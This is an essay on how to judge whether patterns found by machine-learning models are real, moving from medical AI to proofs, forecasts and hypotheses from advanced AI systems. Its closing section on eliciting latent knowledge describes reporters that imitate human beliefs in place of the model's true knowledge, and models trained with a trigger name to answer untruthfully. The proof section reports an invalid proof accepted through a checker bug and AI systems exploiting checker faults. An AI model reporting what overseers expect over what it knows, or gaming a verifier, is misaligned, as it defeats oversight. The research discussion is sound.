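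Hacking's other advice is "Don't just peer: interfere." A biologist who injects fluid into one part of a cell, and watches the needle go in, has more reason to believe that the part exists. The equivalent in medicine is to change the supposed cause and see whether the outcome changes. But an intervention may change something other than the supposed cause. In the Taiwanese trial of ECG warnings, fewer patients died because doctors acted differently, not because anyone altered the feature in the ECG. It is also unclear why successful manipulation should prove that something exists. Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, calls Hacking's argument elusive and finds five ways to read it, each with its own weaknesses.

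Bas van Fraassen, another philosopher, rejects the conclusion about microscopes. On his view, accepting a theory means believing only what it implies about things people can observe. He counts Jupiter's moons as observable, since an astronaut could fly there and look at them, but not platelets, which nobody can see without an instrument. A cautious doctor could likewise trust a model's predictions without believing in the hidden sign behind them. Hacking admits that agreement isn't conclusive. For example, a mirage on a hot road can look like a puddle from several positions.

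### Robustness and shared faults

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, puts the idea more generally. Scientists "triangulate" on a phenomenon by detecting it in several ways, and a finding is robust if those ways are independent. To test this, a team can list the errors that might have produced its result and check whether any of them could affect every study.

The history of Brownian motion shows how varying the conditions can rule out other explanations for a pattern. Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggle in water, which might have meant that living matter moved by itself. Inorganic particles jiggled too, so that explanation was wrong. Other experimenters changed the fluid, the container and the surrounding conditions, and each change ruled out another possible cause. Watching more pollen in the same dish would not have ruled out any of them.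 Physicists eventually took the motion as evidence for molecules.

It is hard to know when the list of errors is complete. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* points out that a family of theoretical models can agree because they all contain the same false assumption. Datasets can also agree because they share a flaw. The networks that predicted race from chest X-rays worked in three collections, perhaps partly because of practices the hospitals shared. Jonah Schupbach's account of robustness addresses part of this problem by counting new evidence as diverse only if it can rule out a rival explanation. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of this account when the agreeing results come from models.

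### Data and phenomena

Researchers also need to be clear about whether their claim concerns data or phenomena. *Saving the Phenomena* (Bogen and Woodward, 1988) distinguishes the two. If a chemist measures the melting point of lead a hundred times, the data are a hundred slightly different thermometer readings. The phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327 °C. Physics can explain the melting point, but any single reading also depends on the thermometer and the person using it.

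An AUROC is data in this sense. The score of 1.00 for detecting autism from retinal photographs describes one set of files from one hospital. The claimed phenomenon is that the retinas of children with autism differ from those of other children. To use the distinction as a test, researchers state their claim without mentioning the dataset and work out what else should be true if the claim is correct. Here, the difference should also appear when both groups are photographed with the same camera in the same weeks.

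Schindler (2009), in *Bogen and Woodward’s data-phenomena distinction*, objects that theory also influences which data scientists consider reliable. In the dispute over the ovarian cancer study, for example, the two sides needed some theory of what was in the blood to settle whether the signals at very low m/z values were noise.

Norelli, Votsis and Williamson, in *The Interplay of Data Phenomena and Models*, object to a different part of the account. They use examples from scientific AI to argue that researchers routinely infer models directly from data, and that such models can sometimes serve as theories. Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, restates and defends the original distinction. Even if Norelli and colleagues are right, a model that predicts one hospital's files might not describe anything outside them.

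### Patterns that only machines can use

These tests are harder to apply when people can't see the pattern. Much of the debate about such patterns concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. A network that correctly recognises a photograph of a panda may call it a gibbon after a change too small for people to notice. Many researchers took this as a sign that networks rely on noise.

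Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks use real but fragile patterns. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an opponent gives every image the most damaging small change allowed. For example, if a faint texture has an average of 0.3 but invisible changes to the images can lower it to −0.2, the texture is useful but not robust.

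To find out whether such features can predict anything by themselves, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals. They altered each training photograph very slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a different class, then labeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

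| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Normal photographs and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% |
| Guessing | 10% |

The fixed rule gave every picture of one class the same wrong label, for example labeling all dogs as cats. A network that learned from these pictures what dogs look like would label real dogs as cats and get almost everything wrong. The 43.7% must therefore come mainly from patterns that people can't see.

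The result for random labels is less clear. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, a 2019 comment on the study, Gabriel Goh trained a simple model using only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the pictures with random labels, so some of the visible information must have remained useful. With the fixed rule it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-rule experiment is therefore better evidence for useful features that people can't see.

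Another critic, Eric Wallace, argued that the second network had learned from the first one, which had seen correct labels and determined how the pictures were altered. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that the first network could have passed on only non-robust features. That is a good reply for the fixed rule. However, the experiment was a held-out test, with test photographs from the same collection as the training photographs, so it can't show whether the invisible patterns are features of dogs and cats everywhere or result from the way people collected and processed these pictures.

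Later studies suggest there may be several kinds of pattern. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to dataset artifacts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in a particular network.

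Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful under other kinds of training. They trained networks with labels and with three methods that learn from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, and divided that accuracy by the accuracy it reached after training on normal pictures. A feature's score was its lowest result across the four methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On a larger collection, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134.

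Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They extracted these features from a network trained with labels, which may have favored that method, but the robust features also came from such a network and remained useful under the other methods. The result is therefore evidence that non-robust features, which are invisible to people, depend more on the training method than robust ones do. It doesn't show that non-robust features are useless for prediction.

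### Useful artifacts

Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), argues that a pattern may be a processing artifact, which an instrument reliably creates when it interacts with the world. Such a pattern is neither noise nor a property of the thing under study. A dataset artifact, by contrast, comes from how the data were collected. The Doppler effect is a familiar example of a processing artifact. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn hasn't changed. Someone who understands the effect can use the shift to measure the train's speed instead of being misled by it.

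Buckner's closest comparison is the Gibbs phenomenon. Mathematicians can approximate a curve by adding up smooth waves, but where the curve jumps, the sum overshoots. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height there. In an ECG, it might therefore help a program time heartbeats, but an engineer who used the same curve to set a pacemaker's voltage could make a serious mistake.

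Some invisible patterns may also be real properties that human senses can't detect. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor and can see contrasts in a bird's feathers that most humans can't. Buckner relates this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", yet scientists investigate only green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice features that were worth tracking. But Quine also expected mature sciences to move beyond these natural categories, so a feature's strangeness to humans isn't enough reason to reject it.

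Buckner suggests separating real patterns from processing artifacts by analysing the same data with many different methods and seeing which features keep appearing. Li and colleagues' experiment was such a test, and the non-robust features did badly. But changing the method can't expose a dataset artifact, because every method would still use the same images. Buckner also notes that researchers don't yet know which network settings create which artifacts, so they don't know what to vary.

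The debate supports being more suspicious of patterns that people cannot see, but not rejecting them. Most of the signal that reveals a person's sex in a retinal photograph remains unexplained, yet teams in five countries have found it. A visible feature, such as a chest tube, can still be a shortcut.

### The link between a model and its subject

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that not knowing how a network works is less of an obstacle than lacking evidence that connects it to what scientists want to understand. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. She starts with a simple model of housing by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two types of coins on a board stand for two groups of people, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other type. The board ends up segregated. This shows how mild preferences could segregate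 a city, but researchers needed evidence about real people to find out whether they do.

She then compares three neural networks that are about equally hard to understand. One recognises skin cancer from photographs, and doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. A second predicts diseases from medical records. It had trouble predicting diabetes without complications, possibly because doctors test for it at routine check-ups, which suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions about whom to test. A third guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites, with AUROCs of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when given five pictures of each person. Its makers took the result as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with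 hormones, so the high score is weak evidence for the theory.

Jensen (2026) replies in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that the comparison with Schelling's board is misleading, because machine-learning models come from data about the world and so already have an empirical basis. In her view, researchers do not know what causes the relation, a gap she calls mechanism uncertainty. This describes sex prediction from the retina well, since the relation is well established but the reason for it is mostly unknown. It fits the autism result less well, because there the relation itself may come from the cameras. Researchers therefore have to deal with both problems, and there is little point in looking for a mechanism before ruling out an artifact.

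As *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* argues, even a perfect model and a perfect explanation of it would not establish a mechanism without outside evidence, such as an experiment on the supposed cause.

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of nineteenth-century doctors, many of whom believed that bad air caused epidemics. Foul smells did predict disease, and cleaning up cities often improved health, so both prediction and intervention seemed to support this belief. More records of smells and deaths would not have exposed the mistake, because smells and germs usually occurred together. Doctors needed evidence from cases where one occurred without the other.

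### How much each test should change a belief

A calculation with Bayes' rule shows why some tests matter more than others. Suppose researchers find 1,000 new patterns, of which 200 are real signs of disease and 800 are artifacts. The 20% share of real patterns and the pass rates below are assumptions for illustration.

| Test | Real patterns that pass (assumed) | Artifacts that pass (assumed) | Real patterns left | Artifacts left | Chance that a remaining pattern is real |
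|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Held-out test | 95% | 90% | 190 | 720 | 21% |
| Different hospital with other equipment | 70% | 10% | 133 | 72 | 65% |
| Negative control | 90% | 30% | 120 | 22 | 85% |
| Another site with the same scanner | 90% | 80% | 108 | 17 | 86% |

The effect of passing a test depends on the ratio of the two pass rates:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of real patterns that pass ÷ share of artifacts that pass)

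The ratio for the held-out test is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so passing it barely changes the probability. The ratio is 7 for the different hospital but only 1.125 for a site with the same scanner. If a team followed the held-out test with four same-scanner sites instead of the different hospital, the probability would rise from 21% to just 30%. Matching the different hospital would take 17 such sites. Even these figures overstate the value of same-scanner sites, since a scanner artifact that passes at one will probably pass at the others too.

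The calculation also assumes that artifacts which pass one test are no more likely than others to pass the next. Suppose instead that the 72 artifacts that passed the test at a different hospital come mostly from habits all hospitals share, and that the negative control was designed to detect something else. If 90% of these artifacts pass the negative control, the same rate as real patterns, the probability that a remaining pattern is real stays at 65%. Another test adds evidence only if it can detect errors the earlier ones would have missed, so a team should choose it on that basis.

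A pattern that fails a test may still be real. In this example, 30% of real patterns fail at the different hospital, and a pattern that fails there has an 8% chance of being real.

The probability that a pattern is real before testing also matters. If 5% of new patterns were real, one that passed all four tests would have a 57% chance of being real. If 50% were real, that chance would be 96%. A known mechanism is a reason to assume a higher starting probability, while a team that searched thousands of outcomes for anything a network could predict should assume a lower one.

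The example does not include proxies. Suppose that 100 of the 800 false patterns are proxies, such as age, and that they pass every test as often as real signs do. Two real patterns would always remain for each proxy, so the probability that a pattern is real could never rise above 67%, however many of these tests a team ran. To exceed that, the researchers would have to compare people of the same age.

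### What the reporting and appraisal rules require

Medicine already has rules for studies of prediction models. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is a 27-item list of what a paper should report. The items include where the data came from, how the data used to build the model differ from those used to test it, how well the model works in important subgroups, and whether the code is available. PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Johanna Damen and colleagues published in 2025, helps reviewers judge the study itself. It has 16 questions about how researchers built the model and 18 about how they tested it.

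REFORMS, a 2024 checklist by Sayash Kapoor, Emily Cantrell and colleagues, covers machine learning in all sciences. Several of its 32 questions are about leakage, including whether each input is legitimate for the task. It also requires researchers to name the population their claim is about and to describe where they would not expect the finding to hold. Of the three sets of rules, it comes closest to requiring researchers to state what kind of discovery they are claiming.

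None of the three requires a negative control, and a paper can follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly while reporting that nobody tested the model at another hospital. TRIPOD+AI is meant to let readers see what the researchers did, which can be enough to reveal a problem. For example, readers could suspect a camera artifact in the retinal study of autism only because Kim and colleagues reported the dates of the photographs. PROBAST+AI goes further by including a question about whether researchers measured the inputs in the same way for everyone.

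Checklists also depend on what researchers believe they did. The error in the genetic test for autism was in the code, so the researchers could have answered every question about leakage in good faith and still been wrong.

Compliance with the earlier versions of the medical rules was poor. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed 152 studies from 2018 and 2019 that used machine learning to build clinical prediction models. They reported in 2022 that the typical study followed 38.7% of the items in the original TRIPOD list. In a 2021 paper in the *BMJ*, they judged 87% of 171 analyses to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of statistical problems. Only 19 of those analyses were external validations, so at most one model in eight was externally validated.

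These figures predate the new rules, so they can't show whether practice has improved since. They also don't directly measure whether a study's findings are true. A study may be right despite a high risk of bias, or may follow every rule and still report a pattern produced by the scanner.

### Matching the standard to the claim

Demanding the same evidence for every use of a model would be wasteful. For example, a hospital predicting which of its own patients will need a bed tomorrow doesn't have to understand the disease.

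| Claim | What researchers need to show | What they can leave open | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern predicts outcomes in one clinic | It works in the clinic's later patients, without leakage, and improves on what staff already know | Whether it is a proxy or a stable local artifact | The timing of laboratory tests, which predicted death better than the result did for 68% of tests linked to death |
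| The pattern predicts outcomes anywhere | The unchanged model works where equipment, patients and disease rates differ | Whether it is a proxy that holds in all these places | The ECG model for a weak heart, with an AUROC of 0.92 at four US sites |
| The pattern shows something about biology | It also passes control tests, remains among people who are alike in the likely proxies, and appears with another way of measuring it | The mechanism, unless the claim includes one | Tumour cells in contact with fat, linked to 1.77 times the rate of death from colorectal cancer |

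When a pattern will be used at only one clinic, it is easy to forget to check how much it adds to the information the clinic already has. Adding retinal photographs to five simple measurements raised the AUROC for predicting cardiac events by only 0.01, so a clinic that already records those measurements would gain little from the photographs, even if the pattern were entirely real. A model that relies on a local artifact also needs regular checks, because a new scanner or a change in who gets tested could make it fail without warning.

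Researchers can't test a model everywhere, so they should state the range of places where they claim its predictions hold. They should also choose test sites that differ in the ways most likely to make those predictions fail.

A claim about biology needs the most evidence because it can be wrong in the most ways. Models that predict BRAF mutations might help a laboratory decide which tumours to test first. But such models did much worse among patients with the same MSI status, so they don't show that the mutation has its own visible effect on the tissue.

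McCormick proposes that anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should do at least one of three things: state the assumptions that make the mechanism identifiable and admit what remains open, run a test in which the competing mechanisms would produce different results, or list the mechanisms that still fit and what evidence would refute them. The last option takes the least work, and a team with a single dataset could always do it. It would show other researchers which experiment to do next, though it would not make the claim true.

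The level of certainty researchers need also depends on the consequences of being wrong. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that higher stakes call for stricter external validation. In a simple version, acting on a pattern is worthwhile if the probability that it is real, times the benefit, exceeds the probability that it is not, times the harm. If the harm would be half as large as the benefit, as it might be for an extra scan, a probability above one third is enough. If the harm would be nine times as large, the probability must exceed 90%, so the pattern that passed all four tests in the example would fall short at 86%.

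## What this means for knowledge taken from advanced AI systems

The models in the earlier examples each did one job, and researchers could compare their output with a diagnosis or a death. General AI systems now produce proofs, forecasts and scientific hypotheses that their users could not have produced and often cannot judge by reading. How much to trust such a result depends on whether people can check it without relying on the system or its training data. Such checks are easiest in mathematics, harder for games and forecasts, and hardest in empirical science.

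### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two sufficiently close points to the same place. The conjecture was that it never sends two distant points to the same place either.

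On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable 5 (Monash University's *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the casual post in which he did so). It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

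2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this by hand. For example, the last coordinate of the second point's image is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the map with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

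The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample, because 1,329 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Mathematicians have since worked out why the counterexample works. The map is a disguised way of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic polynomial with three different factors can be split into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, so three inputs give the same product.

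The counterexample would be just as valid without this explanation, or if nobody knew how Claude had found it. Claude's statements about the conjecture were less reliable. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked about the conjecture a couple of days after the discovery, replied that nobody had found a counterexample. That answer had been correct when people wrote Claude's training text.

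### Machine-checked proofs

Most proofs are too long to check with a few lines of arithmetic. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, or matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 matrix, both formulas contain about 2.4 billion billion products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. VP ≠ VNP means the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication.

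Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum number of steps for an n-by-n matrix. For some constant c and large enough n, it is:

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

Any fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), where the logarithm is to base 2. Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows every multiple of log n, the minimum eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 instead of 4/3.

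Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language for writing proofs as computer code. A program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this certifies the proofs well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally demand.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3). The code also allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes the statement false. An expert would notice this quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these,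 the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did.

The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow. If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem. But someone who studies the written version to learn the method may learn an argument that nobody has checked.

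The checker can have faults too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the developer's account, quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug there. The Lean team fixed the kernel soon after learning about the bug. *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) recommends using the latest version of both programs for proofs that might be malicious.

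Two separately written checkers are still much safer than one, just as dots that appear under two kinds of microscope are more likely to be real. But an AI system that searches for anything a checker will accept may find a fault in each.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a Lean-checked result without studying the proof is basically an appeal to authority. That is fair, but the authority here is a checking program that outsiders can inspect and run, not the AI system that wrote the proof. Running the check may take a large computer, though. Xena reports that compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required a machine with 96 processor cores.

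Even a correct theorem supports only what it states. Fortnow points out that VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP, the better-known question about ordinary computers, because programs limited to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary programs.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

Chess has exact rules, so anyone can test whether a program plays well by having it play. It is harder to test whether an idea extracted from the program is correct. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games.

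AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into lists of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the moves AlphaZero preferred from weaker alternatives it had considered. They kept the patterns that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that helped a second program choose better moves. They used positions where each resulting concept mattered most as puzzles, without naming the concepts. In one puzzle, most players would capture a pawn with the rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to prepare an attack on the other side of the board.

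The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* reports the scores of four grandmasters who solved puzzles without help, saw AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
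| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The first three players attempted 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth attempted 16, for a total of 52 per stage. The group's correct answers rose from 13 to 24. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gain, but the new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles. The scores could also understate what was learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

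The study is good evidence that people can learn to predict some of AlphaZero's unusual moves, but it doesn't show that the grandmasters became stronger players. The researchers could have tested that by having the grandmasters play out the positions against equally strong opponents who had not seen the solutions.

### Forecasts, and tests that models had already seen

Forecasting is a good test because the training data can't contain answers that don't exist yet. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, people and AI programs called bots predict outcomes such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them.

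In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between the professionals and a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but was about 20 points in spring 2025.

Bots have also risen in the rankings of the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have ranked 33rd among all 1,130 people in the spring contest, but also only 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the contest that ended in September.

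A good forecast can still rest on a proxy, namely other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with people with outstanding forecasting records. But for some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, which reflects what traders believe. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters would have scored better by copying the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. To find out what a model adds, researchers have to compare its forecasts with the market price, much as they compared retinal photographs with age and blood pressure.

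Tests with published answers are less reliable. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems that programmers had already fixed in public projects. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions.

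This kind of leakage is called contamination. A model that can solve half of all unfamiliar problems but has memorized the answers to 30% of a benchmark will score 65% (30% from memory, plus half of the remaining 70%). Flawed tests lower the score instead, so the two faults can partly cancel out and leave a score that looks plausible but doesn't reflect the model's ability.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

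A model can predict new cases correctly without having learned the law that produces them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the paths of planets. Its predictions were very accurate, so the researchers tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

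Their test, an inductive bias probe, measures how a model generalises from very little data. They gave the trained network a few examples of the forces on planets, then had it predict other forces. A network that already represented gravity should need few examples. This network predicted the forces poorly, and when they used a program to search for a simple formula that matched its predictions, the result was a nonsensical law.

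Astronomers can track planets without a theory of gravity because the orbits are nearly perfect ellipses. Kepler's third law, which came before Newton's laws, relates the size of an orbit to its period. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year lasts 1.52^(3/2), or about 1.9, Earth years. A network that fits an ellipse to past positions can predict where Mars will be for decades, but it can't predict the path of a rocket that fires its engine.

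*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigated what would make such a network learn forces. With smoother predictions and noise added during training, the network learned to fit ellipses. It developed a representation of Newton's forces only when its input was also limited to the planet's most recent positions. A whole ellipse can't be fitted reliably to the last few positions, but the next position can be calculated from the planet's speed and the force on it.

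The original failure is therefore not a general limit of neural networks. But a researcher who knew only Kepler's laws would have had no reason to choose those settings, and could not have told from the accuracy of the predictions that a law was missing.

### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

In biology, the best independent check is usually a new experiment. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several copies of its Gemini language model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA that travel in virus-like shells could spread between different species of bacteria, a question they had already answered in experiments they had not yet published. The system's top hypothesis, that the shells attach to tails from different viruses, matched the team's results.

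The experiments came before the hypothesis and didn't depend on it, so they are strong evidence that the answer was right. The answer was less new than it first appeared. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team, which described how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. Penadés said that all the information had been published, but in separate pieces. Combining them was useful because the researchers had assumed that the tails had to come from the same cell. But this is a single success on a question chosen by people who knew the answer, so it doesn't show how often the system's hypotheses are right.

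In October 2025, Google and Yale University announced a prediction that nobody had yet tested. Their model, C2S-Scale, learned from data on gene activity in single cells, written as lists of gene names. The researchers had it simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs to find one that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only in the presence of interferon, a protein that cells release during an immune response. The model picked silmitasertib, a drug already in clinical trials for other purposes.

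The team then tested the drug on a type of human cell that was not in the training data. The drug alone had no effect, and a low dose of interferon alone had a small one. Together they raised the cells' display of protein fragments, which the immune system uses to recognise them, by about 50%. This makes it unlikely that the pattern was purely an artifact of the training data, because the prediction covered both when the drug should work and when it should not.

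Google reports that 10% to 30% of the model's top candidates were already known from earlier research, but that this effect of silmitasertib was not. Researchers did already know that the protein the drug blocks influences the immune system, so the idea was not entirely unexpected. The team that built the model also ran the experiment in cell cultures, and another laboratory would have to repeat it to rule out a fault in the original procedure. To measure what the model contributes, researchers could test 20 of its candidates alongside 20 drugs chosen by specialists, without telling the laboratory which drugs came from the model.

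### Learning from a model without letting it act

Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes a proposal called microscope AI. Developers would train a powerful model only to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and then apply that knowledge themselves. The model would never carry out plans. For example, a model trained on millions of patient records might represent a previously unknown cause of a disease. Researchers would extract this idea and test it experimentally themselves, instead of following the model's advice on treatment.

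The main attraction is that people could check each idea before using it, and a model that takes no actions can't do harm by pursuing the wrong goal. But the method still depends on what the model has learned. If the model's accuracy comes from recognizing the scanner, inspecting the model will reveal that it relies on the scanner. Similarly, inspecting the first orbit model would not have revealed gravity.

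The chess study and Goodfire's study of an Alzheimer's model, which found that the model relied on the length of DNA fragments, each recovered a few features from a specialised model. Nobody has extracted more than a small part of what a large general model has learned by inspecting it. Using the model directly is much faster than inspecting it, so companies have little commercial reason to limit themselves to inspection.

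### Eliciting latent knowledge

Asking a system what it has found would be simpler, but its answer may not match its internal information. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal numbers might represent the theft even though the video looks normal.

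Suppose developers train a second network, called a reporter, to read those internal numbers and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward it when its answers match those of people who have studied the video. The reporter could learn either of two strategies:

- A direct translator reports what the system's internal numbers represent.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

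The two strategies give the same answer whenever the human labellers are right, so training on correctly labelled examples can't distinguish between them. If the examples also include cases where the thief fooled the labellers, training favours the human simulator. This resembles the two-hospital example, in which a model that recognised the hospital scored higher than one that recognised the disease. But researchers could test the hospital model at a third hospital, whereas nobody can label cases that are beyond human understanding.

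In early 2022, the center offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for the more promising ideas, but none solved the problem in general.

Later experiments have had partial success. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They used probes to recover the right answers from the models' internal numbers. The best probe closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful settings. For example, if the AUROC were 0.95 without "Bob" and 0.35 with it, the probe would raise the 0.35 to 0.88. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it closed 75%.

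This is encouraging because it suggests that a model can contain a correct answer it doesn't give, and that a probe can find it. But the researchers knew all the answers and had created the mistakes themselves. A method that works without labelled answers would be more useful for new discoveries. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed one that looks for an internal feature with opposite values for a statement and its negation. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many features other than truth satisfy this condition. When they inserted a fictional character's opinion into the text, the method sometimes found that opinion instead of the truth.

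### Truer models or subtler artifacts

More capable systems may learn more accurate models of the world. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it can't have copied those concepts from people and probably learned them because they are useful in chess. Training on more varied tasks can also make shortcuts less effective. Vafa and colleagues found that models with a stronger bias towards the underlying rules did better when adapted to new tasks that depended on those rules. Training and selecting models on many such tasks would therefore favour those that have learned the rules.

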